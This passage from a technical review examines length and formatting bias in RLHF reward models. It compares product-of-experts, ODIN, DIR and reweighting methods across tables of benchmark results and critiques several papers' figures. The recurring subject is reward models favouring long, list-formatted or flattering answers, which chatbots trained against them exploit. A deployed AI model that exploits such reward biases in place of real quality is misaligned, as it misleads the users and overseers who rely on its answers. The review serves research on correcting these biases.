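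*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to make both kinds of edit to responses from 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer. Some rewrites changed the length by adding or removing filler and repetition, while others removed detail or substituted information at about the same length. After a classifier checked whether the meaning had changed, roughly 470,000 pairs of each kind remained.

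This material is well suited to separating the worlds, but a reward model built on OpenLLaMA-3B compared the responses, rather than people. Kim and colleagues flagged a pair as length-biased if changing only the length reversed the model's preference in more than half of the comparisons, and 47.4% of pairs met this criterion. The reversals show how much that reward model depends on length, but they are weak evidence about annotators, because a reward model can exaggerate a cue that people barely use. Counting reversals also misses small effects. In world C, length never outweighs a difference in content, so it would cause no reversals even though it influences every choice.

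The reward model's reversals also determine the new training labels. If it scored a long response A above B, but scored B higher once A had been shortened to B's length, the new pair labels B as better than the shortened A. This assumes that a preference between responses of equal length reflects content. If the reward model scores content inaccurately, the labels will be unreliable too.

The results are consistent with that worry. On Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had chosen a much shorter answer, an existing reward model was right 24.9% of the time before training on the edited pairs and 49.3% afterwards. Its average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, and guessing would give 50%. The model had largely stopped favouring long answers, but these tests give little sign that it had learned to recognise good ones. It was still more useful for training. A language model trained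 against it had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for one trained against the original, and its answers were about half as long.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, collected human judgements on 100 edited pairs for each of five features, with three votes per pair. A language model rewrote a response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten by the model. The researchers compared people's choices on these pairs with the labels in an ordinary training set.

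In the ordinary data, when only one response used list formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the edited pairs, the correlation with people's choices was much higher for list formatting than in the ordinary data, lower for jargon, and about the same for length. People seem to like lists for their own sake, whereas jargon may have won in the ordinary data partly because it came with better answers, as length does in world B. This comparison is only suggestive, because the edited pairs came from different prompts and annotators and, as the researchers note, a feature is easier to notice when nothing else changes.

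Edits that change only the intended feature are also hard to make. In the paper's example of a length edit, a short sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that also mentions jogging, thirty minutes a day and stress hormones. An annotator who preferred the longer version might be responding to the extra information rather than to its length.

Bharadwaj and colleagues gave reward models extra training on edited pairs, always labelling the response with the exaggerated feature as the worse one. This helped where the models had favoured a feature more than people did. Disagreement with the human majority fell by 22.8 points for vague answers and 17.1 for jargon. For list formatting, where the models had already matched people's preferences, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. It also rose for flattery, which the models had favoured less often than people did. In both cases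 the labels penalised a feature the models had not over-favoured, and the models over-corrected much as they would against a mistaken bias expert.

The two studies also differ on what to do with a preference that remains after clean editing. Suppose people choose the padded version of an answer 60% of the time. Kim and colleagues count any preference for the longer of two equally good answers as length bias, so the corrected reward should score both versions equally. For Bharadwaj and colleagues, an ideal reward model scores the edited response higher about as often as people prefer it, so a length expert should leave the 60% preference in place.

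## What experiments show

Most experiments with frozen experts come from text classification, where they make the main model rely less on a known shortcut but usually reduce its ordinary accuracy somewhat. In the main study on reward models, Shen and colleagues trained the bias expert together with the main reward, so the study does not test freezing. Their method led to shorter answers, but the expert may have learned much more than length.

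### Frozen experts in text classification

The classification experiments from 2019 and 2020 used networks far smaller than current reward models, but they test the frozen design directly. For MNLI, He and colleagues froze three experts and trained BERT against each one. Two were the hypothesis-only and bag-of-words experts described earlier, and the third used hand-made features such as the overlap between the sentences and the presence of a negation.

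The table shows BERT's accuracy on MNLI and its F1 score on three parts of HANS, a test set of sentence pairs in which the two sentences share most of their words. The F1 scores are for pairs in which the first sentence does not entail the second. They combine the share of such pairs that the model correctly labels with the share of its "not entailed" answers that are right.

| Expert | Expert's accuracy on MNLI | BERT's accuracy on MNLI | HANS: same words reordered | HANS: fragment of the first sentence | HANS: clause of the first sentence |
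|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | – | 84.5 | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| Hypothesis only | 52.5 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| Bag of words | 66.1 | 82.1 | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| Hand-made features | 65.4 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |

Ordinary BERT predicted "entailment" for almost every HANS pair. Training against any of the three experts corrected much of this bias and lowered MNLI scores by at most 2.8 points.

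He and colleagues say the hand-made expert worked best because they designed it to capture word overlap. This explanation fits the last two columns but not the reordered sentences, where the hypothesis-only expert gave the largest gain. That expert was not given the first sentence, so it could not measure overlap. A main model can therefore come to rely less on a cue even when the expert has not captured it.

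Training against an expert that had the relevant cues did not always help much. Another test set adds irrelevant phrases such as "false is not true" to MNLI sentences, either to introduce a negation or to lower the proportion of words the two sentences share. On entailment pairs, ordinary BERT had an F1 score of 2.4 with the negation phrases and 19.2 with the overlap phrases. The hand-made expert received both cues as inputs, but training against it raised the first score only to 4.3 and lowered the second to 15.0. He et al. suspect that the odd phrases also disturb the model in other ways.

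In an experiment with planted markers, ordinary training worked well until the marker revealed the label in more than about 60% of the training examples. Beyond that point, the hypothesis-only expert prevented most of the damage, but removing exactly the examples whose marker revealed the label worked better. The expert was imprecise because it also accounted for useful information in the sentence, which the main model then could not fully learn.

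The main model must also be able to learn things that the expert cannot. With the bag-of-words expert, accuracy on SNLI fell from 90.8% to 84.7% for BERT and from 85.3% to 62.6% for an older network that compares the sentences word by word. The older network ignores word order, so the expert had already accounted for most of what that network could learn. A length scorer leaves plenty for a large reward model to learn, but a bias expert nearly as capable as the main reward model would not.

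The small expert that Sanh and colleagues used had learned the overlap shortcut almost completely. On HANS, it was right on 99.8% of the entailment pairs and 0.4% of the non-entailment pairs. Training BERT against it more than doubled accuracy on the non-entailment pairs, as described earlier, but lowered accuracy on the entailment pairs from 98.1% to 81.1%. HANS has equal numbers of each, so overall accuracy rose only from 62.4% to 68.8%. Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of six to eight points on each half of HANS.

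Mixing in the ordinary loss looks better on overall HANS accuracy than it did on the difficult pairs alone. Overall accuracy was 67.9%, nearly as high as with the pure product of experts, and BERT lost less accuracy on MNLI.

The benefit did not carry over to every task. In question answering, the product of experts lowered the F1 score on SQuAD, a standard dataset, from 88.7 to 83.1. On two versions with distracting sentences added, the scores barely changed (54.0 to 54.9, and 58.8 to 58.4). Adding the ordinary loss raised those two scores to 56.8 and 61.0 and reversed part of the drop on SQuAD. Sanh and colleagues suggest that the weak expert had learned more useful information in this task, so accounting for all of it was a mistake. In fact-checking, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 60.0% on a test set designed so that shortcuts fail, but fell from 85.6% to 82.0% on ordinary examples.

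None of these experiments isolates the effect of freezing the expert. Sanh and colleagues list published HANS results for a model trained against Clark and colleagues' frozen expert and one trained against Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' jointly updated expert. The model trained against the frozen expert was right on 71.2% of the non-entailment pairs and 64.7% of the entailment pairs, compared with 33.3% and 96.0% for the other model. The difference is large, but the two studies also built their experts differently.

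### A jointly trained length expert

Shen and colleagues built their main reward models, each with seven billion parameters, from BLOOMZ, LLaMA and Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA. Their bias expert was a 560-million-parameter BLOOMZ model with the noisy input and higher learning rate described earlier. They say this rate is typically three times the main model's, but the values they list differ by a factor of only 1.6.

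After training both networks together, the researchers dropped the bias expert and trained chatbots against the main reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They used two preference datasets, HH and rm-static. The table compares the average length of the chatbots' answers before reinforcement learning, after training against an ordinary reward, and after training against the product-of-experts reward. The lengths are probably in characters, since the chatbots could write at most 512 tokens.

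| Model and dataset | Starting model | Ordinary reward | Product of experts | Share of the growth avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, HH | 502 | 513 | 507 | 55% |
| LLaMA, HH | 468 | 503 | 485 | 51% |
| Alpaca, HH | 513 | 689 | 586 | 59% |
| BLOOMZ, rm-static | 494 | 517 | 501 | 70% |
| LLaMA, rm-static | 473 | 513 | 489 | 60% |
| Alpaca, rm-static | 532 | 721 | 617 | 55% |

The method avoided between 50% and 70% of the growth in answer length in every case. Only Alpaca's answers grew much without the method, so the evidence for a substantial effect comes mainly from that model. The rewards were normalised before PPO, so a smaller reward scale cannot explain the shorter answers.

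The reward's correlation with length fell too, but less.

| Main reward | Spearman: ordinary | Spearman: product of experts | Pearson: ordinary | Pearson: product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.387 | 0.235 | 0.393 | 0.299 |
| LLaMA | 0.263 | 0.242 | 0.277 | 0.221 |
| Alpaca | 0.179 | 0.135 | 0.177 | 0.149 |

The Pearson correlations, which measure straight-line association, fell by 16–24%. The Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, fell by 8–39%. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method reduces length bias but may not eliminate it. Such correlations are also poor predictors of how reinforcement learning will affect answer length. The ordinary BLOOMZ reward had the highest correlation with length but hardly lengthened the chatbot's answers, while the ordinary Alpaca reward had the lowest and lengthened them by about a third.

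Annotators compared the Alpaca chatbot trained with the product-of-experts reward to three alternatives on HH, and they preferred the shorter answers. A tie counted as half a win.

| Compared with | Human annotators | AlpacaFarm (automatic) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's chosen answer | 67.7% | 74.4% | 75.3% |
| The starting model | 54.2% | 59.4% | 56.4% |
| The chatbot trained on the ordinary reward | 57.5% | 61.4% | 59.6% |

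According to all three judges, the new chatbot beat the one trained on the ordinary reward by a wider margin than it beat the starting model. If the win rates are reliable, reinforcement learning against the ordinary reward made the chatbot slightly worse, and much of the method's advantage came from avoiding that damage. The human comparison used a limited number of samples, so the three-point gap between the last two rows could be due to chance.

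Shen and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that the shorter answers also get higher reward scores. They scored every chatbot with five reward models, four built on LLaMA or BLOOMZ and one on GPT-J. The GPT-J model gave the product-of-experts chatbot a lower average score than the ordinary one in all six comparisons, by 0.002 to 0.024. That model may give longer answers higher scores simply for being longer, which would make it unsuitable for testing this claim, but the scores do not show a general improvement.

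### What that expert learned

The study's accuracy figures suggest that the bias expert may have captured more than length. In the ablation, which adds or removes parts of the method, the ordinary BLOOMZ reward was right on 66.9% of HH test pairs. The main rewards trained with an expert reached 67.1% and 67.5%, and the bias experts reached 66.7% and 66.6%. On the datasets that Singhal and colleagues examined, always choosing the longer answer was right at most 63.1% of the time. Because the experts nearly matched the ordinary reward model, they probably learned much of what it learned.

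The row labels make the ablation hard to interpret. One row is labelled "w/o PoE" (without the product of experts) but lists an accuracy for a bias expert, which a model trained without the product of experts would not have. The label may be a mistake for "with". The improvements are also small. With 5,000 test pairs, sampling error alone would be about 0.7 points on each figure, more than the largest gain over ordinary training.

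A second set of results, for different model sizes, raises another question.

| Size | Bias expert's accuracy | Main reward's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 56.4% | 57.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| 3 billion | 62.3% | 63.2% |
| 7.1 billion | 66.7% | 67.5% |

In every row, the bias expert and the main reward are within a point of each other in accuracy. The bias expert's 66.7% in the ablation matches the result for the largest size in the table, although the study reports that its expert has 560 million parameters. If both networks changed size together, the ablation may have used a bias expert as large as the main reward. If only the bias expert changed size, a 560-million-parameter expert left the main reward at 57.1%, ten points below ordinary training. An expert with 56.4% accuracy could plausibly be a length scorer, but then the ablation provides little evidence about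 the set-up used for the chatbots.

Shen and colleagues also trained an Alpaca chatbot on the bias expert alone, which shows more directly what the expert rewards. Training on a reward for length alone should push answers towards the maximum length, unless the penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents it. The chatbot's answers averaged 684 in length on HH and 713 on rm-static, slightly shorter than those of the chatbot trained on the ordinary reward.

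On rm-static, the two main rewards trained with the product of experts also scored this chatbot above the one trained on a product-of-experts reward. The LLaMA version's average scores were 3.85 and 3.43. The main reward therefore still gave high scores to much of what the bias expert scored highly. Joint training allows this because the preference loss does not determine which network learns what.

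The formula printed in the paper adds the logarithms of the two networks' rewards, not their margins. Adding logarithms works for probabilities but not for raw scores, and several of the study's average rewards are negative. The formula would still be wrong if all the rewards were positive, because it then applies a softmax and puts the difference between the two responses' results through the usual sigmoid loss. If the softmax runs over the two responses, its outputs are already probabilities, so they differ by at most 1 and the sigmoid can never exceed 73%.

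Taken literally, this loss would also weaken the correction on pairs that the two networks together get wrong, where it matters most. When their combined probability for the chosen response is 0.1, the pair's gradient weight would be 0.12, compared with 0.25 when the probability is 0.5. The standard loss, applied to the sum of the two networks' margins, gives weights of 0.9 and 0.5. The code may have used the standard loss, but the formula isn't enough to confirm this.

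The study is therefore reasonable evidence that a second, jointly trained network can limit growth in answer length. It is weak evidence that this happened because one network isolated length, and it provides no evidence about a frozen expert.

### Length and quality outputs in one network

*ODIN* also trains a length output and a quality output together, but it uses the penalties described earlier to specify what the length output should learn. It starts its reward models from Vicuna-7B and trains them for three passes on 22,065 human comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. People chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs.

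The quality output's Pearson correlation with length on the test set was −0.03. Overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The researchers conclude that the quality output makes better use of content, but accuracy on the two kinds of pair shows a smaller change.

| Reward model | Chosen response is longer | Rejected response is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Length penalties only | 83.3% | 44.8% |
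| Length penalties and orthogonal weights | 82.4% | 45.4% |

When people preferred the shorter response, the corrected model still scored the longer one higher more than half the time. If the 66% share applies to these pairs too, the corrected model scored the longer response higher in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. People chose the longer response less often than either model did.

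A reward can have a near-zero correlation with length across a dataset and still tend to favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt. *ODIN* measures the correlation across responses to many different prompts, some of which call for much longer answers than others, while a ranking compares two responses to one prompt. In the comparison by Zhao, Cai and colleagues, *ODIN* likewise left a gap of about 20 points between the two kinds of pair.

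Chatbots trained on the quality output nevertheless improved. The researchers trained chatbots with many different settings and compared the best GPT-4 rating at each average answer length. With *ODIN*, that rating was higher than with an ordinary reward at every length from 210 tokens upwards, for both reinforcement-learning algorithms tested. This was despite the researchers trying more settings for the ordinary reward, including length penalties and limits on extreme rewards.

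Eight students compared *ODIN*'s best chatbots with the best ones trained on an ordinary reward with a length penalty. The researchers matched the chatbots at three average answer lengths, from about 220 to 265 tokens, and used 60 prompts for each comparison. The students preferred *ODIN* at all three lengths, by a wider margin for longer answers. Because the lengths were matched, this is better evidence that something besides brevity improved than Shen and colleagues' win rates are.

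The length penalty subtracts a fixed score after training. *ODIN* deals with length during training, but it penalises correlation instead of adding a fixed expert's margin, so the argument that adding such a margin is equivalent to subtracting the score afterwards does not apply to it. This result therefore does not show that a fixed expert works better during training than after it. The researchers also note that the penalty removes only a linear relation with length, while *ODIN*'s rank correlations with length disappeared as well.

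### Product of experts as a baseline

More recent work compares its own methods with a product of experts. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* proposes a method called DIR. A small classifier takes the difference between the reward model's internal representations of two responses and tries to predict which response is longer. The reward model learns to fit the preferences while making that prediction difficult. A setting λ controls how strongly it does so. (This λ multiplies a penalty, and is not the strength factor on an expert discussed earlier.)

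The researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B on the Skywork preference dataset. They then used PPO to train two chatbots, one starting from the finished Llama 3.1 8B and the other from an earlier Llama 3 8B model trained only to follow instructions. The table compares DIR with their version of Shen and colleagues' method and with Skywork's own reward model, which doesn't correct for length. The first score is average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills. The MT-Bench score is the win rate against the starting chatbot, and the AlpacaEval score is the length-controlled win rate against a GPT-4 model.

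| Chatbot and reward model | Nine tests | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Skywork | 63.3 | 51.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1, product of experts | 63.1 | 51.3 | 11.4 |
| Llama 3.1, DIR | 66.2 | 56.9 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3, Skywork | 56.9 | 49.4 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3, product of experts | 57.9 | 48.8 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3, DIR | 59.3 | 56.3 | 5.5 |

The product of experts did about as well as the uncorrected reward model, and DIR did better than both on every measure. But the average over nine tests is a doubtful measure of reward quality. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the Llama 3.1 chatbot's accuracy ranged from 30.6% to 55.9% depending on the reward model or method. Preference training is unlikely to have changed the model's knowledge that much, so the form of the answers probably affected the scores.

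The baseline may also differ from the method it represents. The DIR paper describes Shen and colleagues' method as adding a second output to the reward model to predict a length score. That description fits *ODIN* better than Shen and colleagues' method, which used a separate network with noisy input. Neither version freezes the bias expert.

In the Skywork data, chosen responses are on average 84 tokens shorter than rejected ones, which is another reason a length expert might not help. A logistic regression with length difference as its only input and no intercept always gives that input a coefficient with the same sign as the average difference. A length expert fitted to these pairs would therefore favour short answers, and training against it would make the main reward favour long answers more than it would after ordinary training.

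Yet the ordinary reward model trained on the same data had a correlation of 0.53 with length on RM-Bench, which DIR lowered to 0.47. The researchers attribute the correlation to a weakness of the Bradley–Terry objective, which they think leads the model to learn "longer is better" even without such a pattern in the data. The average length difference does not rule out two other explanations: longer answers may win for some kinds of prompt and lose for others, or the base model may already associate detail with quality. In either case, the dataset's overall length pattern does not reliably predict the trained reward model's length bias.

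### Other corrections on RM-Bench

RM-Bench allows a rough comparison with Wang, Donoway and Murfet's reweighting method, which uses no expert. As before, the correct answer is richer in style in Easy pairs and plainer in Hard pairs.

| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | 87.6% | 42.4% | 45 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted | 73.6% | 56.6% | 17 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DIR with λ = 1 | 88.9% | 47.9% | 41 points |
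| Llama 3.1 8B, DIR with λ = 10 | 74.9% | 64.4% | 10 points |

The two studies used different base models and data, so small differences between them mean little. At λ = 1, which the DIR researchers recommend, the gap is still within the range that *SteerRM* reports for uncorrected reward models. DIR closes most of the gap only at λ = 10, where the model loses much of its accuracy on RewardBench. Reweighting and strong DIR both raise accuracy on Hard pairs by about as much as they lower it on Easy ones, so neither makes the reward model much better at recognising correct answers overall. DIR's average over all of RM-Bench rises only from 69.4% to 70.2% as λ goes from 1 to 10.

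### Planted cues in preference data

Planted cues make a cleaner test because the researchers know what the reward model should ignore. In one DIR experiment, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to one response in some of the training pairs, choosing the preferred response in 70% of those pairs. They then measured accuracy on unchanged test pairs and on test pairs with the phrase added to the rejected response. When 80% of the training pairs contained the phrase, the ordinary reward model was 86.4% accurate on unchanged pairs and 79.7% accurate with the phrase added. The model trained with DIR was 87.2% and 86.2% accurate, respectively.

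The researchers left the product of experts out of this comparison because they regard it as mainly a method for length bias. The comparison would have been an easy case for a frozen expert, which would need only one number, since a phrase that appears in the chosen response 70% of the time is worth 0.85 log-odds. Clark and colleagues' independence assumption also holds by design, as in the similar experiment described earlier.

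A small share of biased pairs can create a strong preference. In another experiment, the researchers took 71,600 preference pairs and added examples in which a response in bold type or list form won against the same response without the formatting. The bold examples made up 0.7% of the training pairs and the list examples 1.4%. An ordinary reward model trained on this mixture preferred the bold version of a response 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced these figures to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%.

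In the added examples, formatting was the only difference between the responses, so it decided every choice. In the other pairs, it may have had little influence. An expert fitted to all the pairs would average over both kinds of pair and could give formatting a small margin, even though the reward model had learned to favour it strongly when content was equal.

### A fixed length term in DPO

The same study provides the closest published comparison to a frozen expert on recent models. The researchers trained both chatbots with plain DPO, with Park and colleagues' length-regularised DPO, which uses a hand-set length expert, and with DIR's penalty. A language model then compared their answers with the starting chatbot's on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

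| Training | Llama 3: win rate | Llama 3: length | Llama 3.1: win rate | Llama 3.1: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 38.6% | 437 | 44.1% | 701 |
| DPO with the length term | 41.0% | 407 | 46.6% | 691 |
| DPO with DIR's penalty | 45.3% | 405 | 49.1% | 685 |

The fixed term raised both chatbots' win rates by about 2.4 points and slightly shortened their answers. A gain of that size could be noise on a benchmark of a few hundred prompts, but both chatbots improved. All the win rates were below 50%, so the judge preferred the starting chatbots to every version trained with DPO. The length term made almost no difference on the nine tests of knowledge and reasoning.

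DIR's penalty also did better than the fixed term here, but by less than the study claims. The study reports that the Llama 3 chatbot averaged 60.1% on the nine tests with DIR, against 53.3% with plain DPO. But the nine scores it lists for DIR average 56.3%, which reduces the gain from 6.8 points to 3.1.
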